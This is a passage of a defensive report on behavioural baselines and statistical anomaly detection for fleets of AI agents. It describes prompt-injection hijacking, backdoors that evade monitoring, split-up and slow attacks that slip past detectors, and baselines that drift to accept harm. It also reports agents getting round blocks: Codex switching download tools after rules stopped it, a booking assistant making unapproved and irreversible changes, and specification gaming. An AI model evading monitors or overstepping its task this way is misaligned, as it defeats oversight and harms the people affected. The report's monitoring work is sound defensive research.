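# Anomaly detection and behavioral baselines for fleets of AI agents

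## What a behavioural baseline is, and why agents do not fit the ones made for people

A behavioural baseline is a description of normal behaviour, learned from past data, that people or software compare new behaviour against. Security teams have long kept baselines for employees' accounts so they can spot unusual activity that may come from a stolen password or a dishonest employee. Many organisations now also run AI agents, which here means language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, a database or a browser. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using rules or behavioural baselines to detect anomalies in running agents.

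An employee in a finance department opens about forty files a day, between nine and six. One night the employee's account reads 5,000 files at 3 a.m. Both the hour and the volume are far outside the employee's usual pattern, so an analyst has good reason to call the employee. An agent that matches invoices to purchase orders for the same department also reads 5,000 files at 3 a.m., but the department scheduled it to, and it did the same the night before. If one of the invoices contained a hidden instruction, and the agent followed it and sent suppliers' bank details to an outside address, the hour and the number of files would be the same as on a normal night.

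Night work of this kind is plausible. In January 2026 an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted about a routine it runs at 3:00 a.m. while its owner sleeps. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces the post, which is weak evidence that the routine ever ran. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security officer at Exabeam, which sells behavioural analytics, argues that neither night-time activity nor high volume is suspicious in an agent. The company has an interest in saying so, but the view is common. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to a US government call for comments on agent security that the principles of computer security still apply and the practices need adapting.

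### Terms

An instance is one running copy of an agent. Many instances may share the same model, instructions and credentials. A run is one instance's work on one task, from start to finish. A trace is the stored record of a run, containing its messages, tool calls, results and, if the operator keeps it, the model's reasoning. A fleet is all the agent instances that one organisation operates or serves. If a company's finance department starts 200 copies of its invoice agent each night, one per supplier, those 200 instances complete 200 runs and leave 200 traces. The instances belong to the same fleet as the company's coding assistants and help-desk agents.

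A per-instance baseline describes one agent or one instance and compares it with its own past. A fleet-level baseline describes a quantity computed over many instances, such as the total number of files read in a night, the rate of failed log-ins or how similar runs are to one another. A peer group is a set of agents or people with the same job, and each member is compared with the group's current behaviour. Peer comparison does not require a long history of the individual, which is a considerable advantage when an agent runs for only a minute.

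Three measures describe how well a detector works. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Suppose a fleet completes 10,000 runs, 10 of them harmful, and a detector flags 8 of the harmful runs and 100 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 80%, its false positive rate is about 1%, and its precision is about 7%, since only 8 of the 108 flagged runs are harmful. The effect of a false alarm depends on who receives it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, says that a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes, but warns that users will lose trust within a day in a detector that interrupts them at every software build.

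### How the software learns what is normal for a person

The idea goes back to computer scientist Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model, which became the basis of most later systems. Its system keeps a historical profile of each user, matches each new audit record to the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. It needs no knowledge of the particular machine, its weaknesses or the type of intrusion. The research firm Gartner coined the current name, user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), in 2015. The "entities" are devices, servers and applications, which the software profiles alongside people.

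Microsoft's monitoring product, Sentinel, is a documented example of how software builds a behavioural baseline. It first collects logs of sign-ins, changes to accounts and groups, cloud administration, and Windows events such as a log-on or the start of a new process. From these it computes features for each account, including the action, application, browser, country, device, internet provider and resource. For most of these features, it checks whether the activity is new for the user, and whether it is rare for the user, among the user's peers or in the whole organisation.

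The length of the baseline depends on what the software is checking. It looks back 180 days to determine whether a user is performing an action for the first time, 90 days for a new country, and 30 for a new browser. It uses the last 10 days to determine what is uncommon for the user, and the last 7 to detect a burst of similar operations. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, it finds a user's peers by ranking colleagues on shared security groups, mailing lists and the like, and stores the top 20. Small groups count for more than large ones, presumably because two people on a five-person mailing list have more in common than two people on the all-staff list.

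The software then scores each activity from 0 to 10, with 10 for the most abnormal. UEBA products commonly add these scores into one risk score per account, so an account with four small anomalies in a day can rank above one with a single larger anomaly. High scores trigger alerts, which an analyst in a security operations centre investigates. The analyst is essential because the software detects only a difference from usual behaviour, and Microsoft cautions that an anomaly does not necessarily indicate malicious or even suspicious behaviour.

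The main alternative to anomaly detection is to match activity against known attack patterns. A pattern rule describes something attackers do, and it needs no history, so it works on the first day. When it matches, the analyst can see from the rule what was found. But it misses attacks its author did not foresee. A baseline can catch a new attack, though it also flags new activity that is harmless.

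Agents also cause trouble for pattern rules. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examined a week of data from June 2026 and found AI coding agents setting off the company's rules for detecting intruders. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56% of the blocked activity, counted by number of machines. In one case, OpenAI's agent Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and a rule blocked it. After several more attempts, Codex switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool, and a different rule blocked that. Switching methods after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but Sophos now sees harmless agents do it routinely. The data cover only activity that set off rules, so they can't be used to calculate a false positive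 rate, and Sophos calls them a first pass.

### What the software assumes about people

Sentinel's features are sensible ones for employees. They rest on assumptions about how people work, however, and agents break nearly all of them.

People post during waking hours and are largely absent overnight, while OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, triggers posts on a fixed schedule, by default every 30 minutes. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses this difference to separate human from automated posting. Office hours are therefore of little use as a baseline for an agent, but timing still carries some information. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examined the 20 most active agents on Moltbook and found that none spread its activity evenly over the 24 hours, and several concentrated it in windows of two to six hours. The analysis included agents with a lifespan of only a day, so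 some of these windows may reflect a single burst of activity rather than a daily pattern.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looked at the gaps between posts instead, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. A value below 0.5 suggests a timer, and a value above 1.0 suggests a person prompting the agent. The median among 9,838 accounts was 1.08, which suggests that people were prompting more than half of them, though the paper acknowledges that other factors could produce the same irregularity. These thresholds come from a social network and should not be applied to an invoice agent, but it is still useful to compare each run with the agent's own timetable and with whatever was supposed to start it. A run that no timer, ticket or request triggered is worth investigating at any hour.

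A second assumption is that a user can only be in one place at a time. A UEBA system flags "impossible travel" when one user signs in from New York and London within the same hour. Microsoft's *Tutorial* lists this as a common false positive even for people, because the user may have connected through a virtual private network that hides their true location. An agent runs in a data centre, perhaps in several at once, and its network address depends more on where the cloud provider has spare capacity than on the agent itself.

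The address at the other end of the connection is more useful. *Detecting Shadow AI* compares an agent with a "behavioural twin" that runs the same script with the same shell and the same pattern of connections, but contacts a different remote service. A rule that ignores the identity of that service must flag both or neither, while the paper's detector, which checks for the address range of a language-model provider, flags only the agent. The paper tests whether a program is an agent at all, and detecting harmful agents is harder. Destinations can still help with that, because they can differ even when the rest of the behaviour looks the same. The invoice agent needs to contact only a few services, so a monitor can flag a connection to an unfamiliar upload site.

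Volume is a less useful feature for agents than for people. An employee has a typical day's work, so a sudden tenfold increase is odd. An agent's volume depends on the size of its task, which may be 300 invoices in midweek and 5,000 at the end of the month. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also points out in *Back to the Future* that agents can operate at far greater speed and scale than a person. A better feature is which data the agent touched. Reading 50 personnel files would be unusual for this agent, even though reading 5,000 invoices is ordinary. Where the size of the task is on record, volume can still be used as a ratio, such as files read per invoice processed, which should stay about the same on quiet and busy nights.

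Human intruders, like employees, move between systems at a human pace, so a defender may have hours between the first odd log-in and the theft of data. An agent can call dozens of services within seconds as part of one legitimate workflow, so rapid movement no longer distinguishes an attack, and an analyst who takes ten minutes to reach an alert may find that the run has already ended. The order of the calls is still useful evidence. An invoice agent normally reads an invoice, looks up the purchase order and writes to the ledger. If it instead reads the supplier table, compresses the result and opens an outside connection, that sequence is strange at any speed. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ similarly advises looking at what happened before and after the attempted access.

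UEBA also assumes that each account is used by one person. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own credentials, so the log under one name mixes the person's actions with the agent's. Companies also give one key to many agents. If 200 invoice agents share a credential, the account's baseline describes their combined activity, and a single hijacked instance contributes only half a per cent of it. The mix of tools called in each run can separate the instances again, since one that starts using a shell will stand out when the other 199 use only the database. But this works only if the log identifies the instance or the run. Both NIST and the Australian Signals Directorate want each agent to have its own identity, which is close to a precondition for baselines.

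The final assumption is that an identity lasts. Sentinel treats an account as new for its first 30 days. It draws peers from mailing lists, and it can estimate the damage a compromised account could do only if the directory names the user's manager. NIST notes that short-lived agents are common. An instance that exists for forty seconds is always new and has no past activity to compare against. The baseline therefore has to be tied to something that lasts longer, such as the agent's role or its combination of model, instructions and tools, with current peers as a second comparison. That requires storage and record-keeping across sessions, which agent frameworks did not provide as of April 2026, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

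One feature, whether the actions fit the assigned task, needs no history. According to *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), existing systems verify an agent's identity and permissions but rarely check whether the owner would have wanted the action. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security updates. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission for both and does both without breaking any access rule, but deleting firewall logs is not part of installing updates. The weakness of this feature is that it requires judgement. Somebody must have written the task down, and a person or another model must decide what it reasonably includes, which could be nearly anything for a task like "fix the billing problem".

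### Where agents are easier to profile, and where harder

In some respects an agent is a better subject for a baseline than an employee. Many agents have one narrow job and a handful of tools. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that programmed objectives and constraints make agents more predictable than people in some ways. A company that knows its finance agent should not access the personnel system can write that rule without learning it from data. Copies of an agent are also useful for comparison, because 200 instances with identical instructions form a far closer peer group than any human department.

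The records can also be much more complete than those kept on employees. An agent acts through tool calls, and the operator's software can store every call with its arguments and result, whereas an employee's log shows that a file was opened but not why. In practice the records have gaps. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may do part of their work outside the monitored system, and that agents may start sub-agents that operators cannot always see. It also warns that the logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured. This can make even a complete record hard to search, and therefore less useful.

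An agent's work can change from one run to the next. *TraceAegis* (2025) models an agent as a policy, a function that takes the history of its interactions and returns its next action. If that history changes because the agent is given another task or document, the same agent behaves differently even though nothing is wrong. Even identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and the agent's environment varies. A coding agent that debugs a database one day and builds a web page the next may have no typical day to use as a baseline.

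Model updates have no real human counterpart. When a supplier replaces the model, every instance's behaviour may change at the same time. Per-instance baselines would then raise false alarms across the whole fleet, and an operator who immediately relearns them risks accepting a harmful change along with the harmless one. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* treats separating legitimate adaptation from compromise as the central difficulty and offers no ready solution.

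Some threats may also go months without causing any deviation from the learned baseline. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* concludes that behavioural monitoring cannot detect such a backdoor, because there is no anomaly before the trigger, and afterwards the response looks like intended behaviour unless the defender knows the trigger. This is right about behaviour before the trigger but seems too strong about behaviour afterwards, since a backdoor that makes the invoice agent upload files to a strange address would produce an anomaly like any other. The conclusion does hold for a backdoor whose effects stay within the agent's usual calls.

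### Three causes of abnormal behaviour

An outsider may have hijacked the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads as part of its work. *TraceAegis* distinguishes attacks through the user's instructions from attacks through tool responses, and notes that a user's instructions may simply fall outside the agent's intended scope. An attacker can also steal the agent's credentials or compromise a tool it relies on. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action. Because a hijacked agent previously behaved as intended, a baseline can detect a change in its behaviour, perhaps just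 after it read a certain document.

An outsider may instead use agents as tools. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes attackers building AI models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools. The victim has no baseline for someone else's agent and sees only its effects on the network. The company that serves the model may have the agent's traces, but the agent is doing what its user wants and may have done so since its first run. If so, the company has no legitimate past behaviour to compare against, and has to compare the agent with other customers' agents or with known forms of misuse.

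An agent can also go beyond its task without any attacker involved. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* lists this separately from hostile input and tampered models, and gives the example of specification gaming, in which the agent satisfies the letter of its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), drawing on a report by ABC News, describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant asked to book gym classes made unapproved changes in an Australian booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

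In a case like the gym booking, the credentials are genuine and the trace may contain no hostile text. The agent is pursuing its assigned goal, but by means that don't fit the assignment. Comparing the agent with its peers may also fail, because instances of the same model can share a bad habit. If all 200 take the shortcut, none of them is unusual. The causes can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Baker expects that an external attacker working through an agent might not look very different from a company's own agent pushing against its limits. The remedies differ, however. A hijacked agent needs new credentials and a search for the injected text, an attacker's account needs to be closed, and an agent that overreached needs different instructions or narrower permissions.

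### Harm in small pieces

The harmful acts described so far are large enough to see in one run, if the detector has the right feature. Low-and-slow activity stays small at each moment but continues for a long time, as when an invoice agent copies three suppliers' bank details a night for a year. A split-up attack divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless and spreads them across separate runs, instances or accounts. For example, one run lists the tables in a database, another writes an export script and a third opens an external connection.

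## The statistics of watching one agent and watching the whole fleet

Arithmetic shows which of these harms a monitor can find by watching each agent and which it can find only by watching the fleet. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of one agent, and each reads an average of 100 sensitive records a day. The daily counts follow a normal, bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation, or typical day-to-day variation, of 10. The monitor raises an alarm at 3 standard deviations above the average, or 130 records. A harmless instance reaches that threshold about once in 740 days, so 1,000 harmless instances produce about 1.35 false alarms a day.

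The fleet's total averages 100,000 records. If the instances vary independently, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of their number, to 10 × √1,000, or about 316 records. This is much smaller than 1,000 × 10 because instances that read more than usual partly cancel those that read less.

### Extra reading by one instance, by all and by thirty

Suppose one hijacked instance reads 60 extra records. Its count of 160 is 6 standard deviations above its own average, which almost never happens by chance. The fleet total also rises by 60, but that is only 0.2 of the total's standard deviation, so a monitor that watches only the total will almost certainly miss it.

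Now suppose that every instance reads 3 extra records, perhaps because someone has altered the instructions they share. Each instance is only 0.3 standard deviations above normal, so the monitor raises about 3.5 individual alarms instead of 1.35, an increase an analyst could easily attribute to chance. But the fleet's total rises by 3,000 records, or 9.5 standard deviations. Similarly, a site's total of failed log-ins can reveal password guessing spread across many machines, even when each machine fails only a few times.

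Companies can miss this kind of pattern because different teams watch different agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a scenario in which a group of support agents passes slightly more cases to senior staff than usual. The rise is 1.3 standard deviations, below the local alarm threshold of 2, so the group's monitor reports normal operations. If three independent groups each had a rise of 1.3, the combined rise would be about 2.3 standard deviations, but nobody would calculate it unless the monitors shared data.

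The intermediate case, in which thirty instances each read 20 extra records, is harder to detect. Each of them is 2 standard deviations above normal. The fleet's total rises by 600 records, or 1.9 standard deviations, which is too little for an alarm, and only about five of the thirty cross the individual threshold of 130. But the number of instances above 120 records rises from about 23 to about 37. That number has a standard deviation of 4.7 on normal days, so this is a rise of about 3 standard deviations.

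| What happens that day | Individual alarms | Rise in fleet total, in standard deviations | Instances above 120 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 1.35 | 0 | 23 |
| One instance reads 60 extra | 2.35 | 0.2 | 24 |
| Every instance reads 3 extra | 3.5 | 9.5 | 45 |
| Thirty instances read 20 extra | 6.1 | 1.9 | 37 |

Higher criticism, a method for finding weak signals in a few members of a large group, is based on counting the moderately high instances. The statistician John Tukey introduced it in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising.

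Tukey used one threshold. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, try all of them up to a limit and keep the most surprising result. For the fleet, the monitor first turns each instance's count into a p-value, the probability that a harmless instance would read at least that many records. It sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and gives the i-th one, p, the score

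√n × (i/n − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

The numerator is the share of instances at least this extreme minus the share expected by chance, and dividing by the denominator expresses that difference in standard deviations. The largest score across all thresholds is the higher-criticism statistic. When thirty instances each read 20 extra records, the average score is 3.0 at a threshold of 120 records and 4.1 at a threshold of 130, because about 6 instances pass 130 when only 1.35 would be expected to by chance.

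Because the method takes the highest of many scores, it needs a higher threshold than a single test. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) found by simulation that the threshold for 1,000 tests should be 3.17 if the operator accepts a false alarm on 5% of days. This applies to a version that ignores p-values below 1/n, where the scores are erratic. The thirty instances would exceed this threshold on most days. If the operator accepts a false alarm on only 0.1% of days, the threshold rises to 5.03, and their average score of 4.1 falls below it.

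The 2004 paper also explains when the extra work is worthwhile. Its results hold for very large groups, so they are only a rough guide for 1,000 instances. A total starts to respond when the number of affected instances exceeds the square root of the fleet size, here about 32. Looking for the single most extreme instance works as well as any method when fewer than about 6 are affected, which is roughly the fourth root of 1,000. Higher criticism has its advantage between those numbers, but it cannot find everything. If 60 instances each read 10 extra records, the company loses 600 records that day, but the total moves by 1.9 and no count of high instances does better.

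### Copies of one model move together

All of this assumes that the instances vary independently, which is a poor assumption for copies of one model. They receive the same model update on the same day, and someone who edits their shared instructions edits them for all 1,000. A slow database or the end of the month also affects every copy at once, and the copies are likely to respond to it in the same way. With a correlation of ρ between any two instances, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) grows by a factor of

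1 + (n − 1)ρ.

A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice between any two instances. But in a fleet of 1,000, it multiplies the variance of the total by about 11, raising the standard deviation from 316 records to 1,048. When every instance reads 3 extra records, the increase in the total is then equal to 2.9 standard deviations instead of 9.5, and so falls just below the alarm threshold.

An operator who does not know about the correlation would instead set the threshold for the total too low, at 3 times 316, or about 950 records above average. That is only 0.9 of the true standard deviation, so the fleet would cross it on about 18% of ordinary days rather than once in two years. Enlarging the fleet does not help much. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) explains that correlated reports carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The number shrinks by the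 same factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the total. With a correlation of 0.01, the 1,000 instances are worth 91 independent ones, and a fleet of any size is worth at most 100.

The correlation between real copies depends on what the monitor measures. Bara had one small language model read short memos and estimate a fictional company's revenue. When the model read the same memo repeatedly, its errors had a correlation of 0.72. A procedure that treated 32 such readings as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the right answer only 26% of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran the same model, they failed together on 90% of the missions where either failed. Their failures were less correlated when the second agent ran a different model,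 but choosing that model from another vendor made no clear further difference.

Different models share errors too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. A company therefore cannot rely on mixing models to make its agents' errors independent.

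These experiments measured mistakes, so 0.72 and 0.77 don't belong in a formula about records read per day. The operator can estimate the right number from the fleet's own history. If the total has varied by about 1,048 records on normal days, and would have varied by 316 if the agents were independent, the average correlation is about 0.01. The estimate needs a few months of data from days when nothing was wrong, and a change of model may make it obsolete.

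Comparing each instance with its peers removes much of the variation they share. The monitor subtracts the day's group average from each instance's count, so a busy day that adds 15 records to every count doesn't change the differences. The hijacked instance that reads 60 extra records still stands out clearly. But peer comparison cannot detect a change common to all the instances, however large. If every instance reads 3 extra records, the group average also rises by 3, and the subtraction removes the harmful reads along with the ordinary variation.

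An operator therefore needs to watch the group average as well and, when it moves, look for an explanation, such as the number of invoices received that day or a logged change to the instructions. Updating the fleet in stages also helps. If the 500 instances with the new model read more and the 500 with the old one do not, the update is probably responsible, whereas a rise in both halves needs another explanation.

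Correlation affects higher criticism less than it affects the total. For the thirty instances, a correlation of 0.01 lowers the score at the 120-record threshold from 3.0 to about 2.0, and the shift in the total from 1.9 to 0.6. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (Gong, Kipnis and Xie, 2024) describes the method as robust to mild dependence and points to an adapted version for stronger dependence.

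### Adding up small excesses over time

The daily alarm has no memory. If one instance reads 3 extra records every day, an alarm at 130 will take 288 days on average to go off, and when it does, the count that triggers it will look like an ordinary false alarm. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a better tool for this. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories use it to notice when a production process has shifted slightly. Each day the monitor calculates

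Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − K)

where xₜ is the day's count and μ is the normal average. K is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from piling up. The monitor raises an alarm when C passes a threshold, H. Because C never falls below zero, an agent cannot build up credit with months of light reading and spend it later.

Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, set K to half the shift that the operator wants to detect. For a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, K is 0.15. They estimate the waiting times with an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. With b = H + 1.166, and everything in standard deviations, the average number of days before a false alarm is

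(e^(2Kb) − 2Kb − 1) / (2K²)

and the average number of days needed to detect a shift of exactly 2K is

(e^(−2Kb) + 2Kb − 1) / (2K²).

If H is 11, a harmless instance raises a false alarm about every 750 days, so 1,000 instances raise 1.33 a day. That rate is almost the same as the daily alarm's, but the average time to detection falls from 288 days to about 59. By the time an instance is detected, it has read nearly 180 extra records, and the analysts have dealt with about 80 false alarms from the rest of the fleet.

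The approximation is good enough for this purpose. *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components* (Chen, Yang and Yao, 2018) compared it with simulations. For a shift of half a standard deviation, in a chart that gives a false alarm every 200 steps, the formula predicted detection after 21.72 steps and the simulation gave 21.67.

Raising H is an efficient way to reduce false alarms. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, but the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. Raising H to about 23 would reduce false alarms across the entire fleet to one a month, roughly 40 times fewer, and lengthen the delay from 59 days to 138. That delay might be tolerable if the extra records are three customer files a day, but not if they are three passwords.

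The same rule works on the fleet total. When the sixty instances each read 10 extra records, the total rose by only 1.9 standard deviations, too little to detect from a single day's figures. A CUSUM designed for a shift of that size detects it in three to four days and raises a false alarm about once every two years. If the correlation between instances is 0.01, detection takes about 24 days. It would take longer still if the shared movement lasted from one day to the next, because the formula also treats the days as independent.

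Gong and colleagues run a CUSUM on every instance, convert each running sum into a p-value and apply higher criticism to the full set. This combines evidence over time and across the fleet. When the procedure raises an alarm, it also lists as suspects the instances whose p-values are no larger than the one that gave the highest score. The list will include harmless instances, but an analyst might have only 40 instances to check instead of 1,000.

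An agent that exists for only a minute cannot build up 59 days of history. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applied sequential detectors to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools. The fixed detector was set to detect a rise in bad outcomes from an assumed 5% of clean tasks to 50%, a far larger change than any in the fleet example. It raised an alarm in 31 of 48 streams of four tasks each, and the other 17 ended before it could. A more flexible detector, which did not assume a particular size of change, raised an alarm in only 25. The paper concludes that short deployments also need limits on access and checks during the run. An operator can also keep the running sum, like the baseline, for the agent's role or for the customer account it works on.

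### Rolling and fixed baselines

A CUSUM needs to know the normal average, and most monitoring software keeps that average up to date by moving it towards recent behaviour. The 10-day window in Microsoft's Sentinel is a rolling baseline. A common version replaces the old baseline each day with

new baseline = old baseline + λ × (today's count − old baseline)

where λ is the update rate. At 0.1, the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards each new count. This is useful when the agent's work changes, because false alarms stop after a week or two.

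An agent's own baseline also adapts to harm that grows slowly. If the agent's daily count rises by a steady amount d, the baseline soon rises just as fast and stays d/λ below it, where λ is the baseline's update rate. With an update rate of 0.1, an instance that reads half a record more each day settles at 5 records above its baseline, which is half a standard deviation and will seldom cause an alarm. After 200 days the instance reads 200 records a day instead of 100 and has read about 10,000 extra records in total, but it still looks almost normal compared with its recent past. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) lists among the known problems of anomaly detection that an attacker may teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary.

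A fixed reference profile solves this problem. The operator records normal behaviour once, during a period that someone has checked, and compares all later behaviour with that record. In the example, the agent would be 3 standard deviations above the fixed average on day 60 and 10 above it on day 200. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply this method to the mix of actions an agent takes, comparing a sliding window of recent activity with a reference session in which the agent complied with its rules. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no actions in common.

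*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues against fixed baselines because agents that interact with one another drift naturally, which soon makes a fixed baseline useless. The objection is fair for agents that learn from each other, and it partly applies to any agent whose tasks change. But a baseline that follows every drift cannot distinguish natural drift from harmful drift either. The practical answer is probably to keep both a rolling baseline, which catches sudden jumps, and a fixed one, which catches slow growth, with a person approving each replacement of the fixed baseline and recording the reason.

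Replacing the profile frequently can increase false alarms, because each new one starts with little data. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested a general monitor on programs that play the video game Seaquest. The monitor raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged episodes when it had 20 normal episodes to learn from, 6% when it had 10, and 9% when it had 5. An operator who relearns the profile after every model update should therefore expect more false alarms for a while after each one.

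### A few harmful runs among very many

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a fleet completes 100,000 runs a day, 10 of which are harmful, and its detector has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 8 of the harmful runs and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Only 8 of the roughly 1,008 alerts are true, a precision of 0.8%. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing one day's alerts takes about 168 hours.

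Axelsson made the same point about computer networks, using the example of a small site that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even if a detector recognised every intrusive record, it would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations and other plants which suggests that most people stop trusting an alarm long before its accuracy falls that low.

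Better recall hardly changes this result. If the detector in the fleet example caught all 10 harmful runs, 10 of its 1,010 alerts would be true. For half the alerts to be true at the original recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.008%.

A second check on the flagged runs is a more realistic way to get there. If it also has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 6 harmful runs and 10 harmless ones remain. An analyst can read 16 traces in a day, but the two checks together miss nearly 4 of the 10 harmful runs. If both checks use the same language model, the second may repeat many of the first one's mistakes, as the paired agents of Bhardwaj and colleagues did, and leave far more than 10 false alerts.

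The calculation also depends on what counts as one case. Axelsson concedes that the calculation may be too pessimistic for anomaly detection, because an intruder who uses a stolen account may affect many records. Likewise, a detector that groups agent runs by role has hundreds of chances to catch a year of small thefts, while one that judges every run alone has only one weak chance at a time. The fleet total is the extreme case of grouping. It needs one test a day, and a threshold of 3 standard deviations gives one false alarm in two years if the operator has the right standard deviation. But the analyst cannot tell from the total which of the 100,000 runs to open.

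### What the numbers assume

Besides independence, the example assumes that daily counts follow the normal curve, but real counts often have more extreme values. If the counts followed a fatter-tailed curve with the same standard deviation (Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom), the 1,000 harmless instances would produce 5.9 alarms a day instead of 1.35. An operator who assumed the normal curve would expect almost the same number when thirty instances each read 20 extra, and so would suspect a theft every day.

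The remedy is to estimate the tail from real data. In a genetics example, Donoho and Jin's 2015 review applied higher criticism to 3,571 gene measurements from leukaemia patients and obtained a score of 6.1. Under the theoretical curve, the probability of so high a score by chance was about 0.00005. When they estimated it by shuffling the actual data, it was about 0.01, or 200 times larger. The score was still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence was considerably weaker than the theory implied. A fleet operator can make a similar check by computing the score on many past days that turned out to be harmless.

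The example also assumes that the monitor counts the right thing, but the number of records an agent reads doesn't show where it sends them. Adding more features brings back false alarms, since 50 features on each of 1,000 instances would produce about 68 a day at 3 standard deviations. The example assumes, too, that normal behavior stays stable long enough to measure. If an agent's instructions change every week, the operator may never collect enough comparable days to estimate a correlation of 0.01, and the threshold for the total would then be partly a guess.

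### Knowing which runs belong together

A monitor must identify which runs belong together before it can add up their small harms. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) proves that records of requests alone cannot show which unlinked accounts pool their answers. Clustering similar requests can suggest that accounts belong together but cannot prove it, because unrelated accounts often make the same requests.

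Text similarity can be a misleading guide to how many separate sources lie behind a set of reports. Bara tested a program that estimated this number by grouping reports with similar text. Changing how the reports presented their content changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources changed it by only 0.04.

A company that runs its own agents can avoid this guesswork because it issues every agent's identity and can record who requested each run, which agent started it and which task it serves. It also holds the execution traces, which show what each run did with its results and where it sent them. If the three runs in the earlier example of a split-up attack have the same task number, the company can examine them as a single sequence. It can also keep one CUSUM of sensitive records for each requester, covering all the instances that requester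 uses. A public service whose customers can open new accounts has no such record, and would have to demand proof of identity or restrict what customers do with the answers.

The advantage depends on careful record-keeping. If 200 instances share a credential, or an agent starts sub-agents without passing on the task number, the company can't tell which activity belongs together, even inside its own network. The records also cover only the company's own systems. When an employee does part of the work through a private account with a public service, only the service can see that part, and it can't see the rest.

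## What monitoring of people and networks has shown

Long before companies had agents to monitor, security researchers watched individual office workers for unusual behaviour and tracked total failed log-ins to detect attacks that no single source revealed. Agent monitoring methods come largely from this work.

### Searching for dishonest employees

In 2010 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a programme to find insiders who steal from their employers or sabotage them. The company SAIC and four universities built a system called PRODIGAL for the programme. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues tested PRODIGAL on two months of data from an organisation they could not name, and reported the results in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013). Software on the computers of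 about 5,500 people recorded log-ins, file accesses, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing, about 1,000 actions per person per day.

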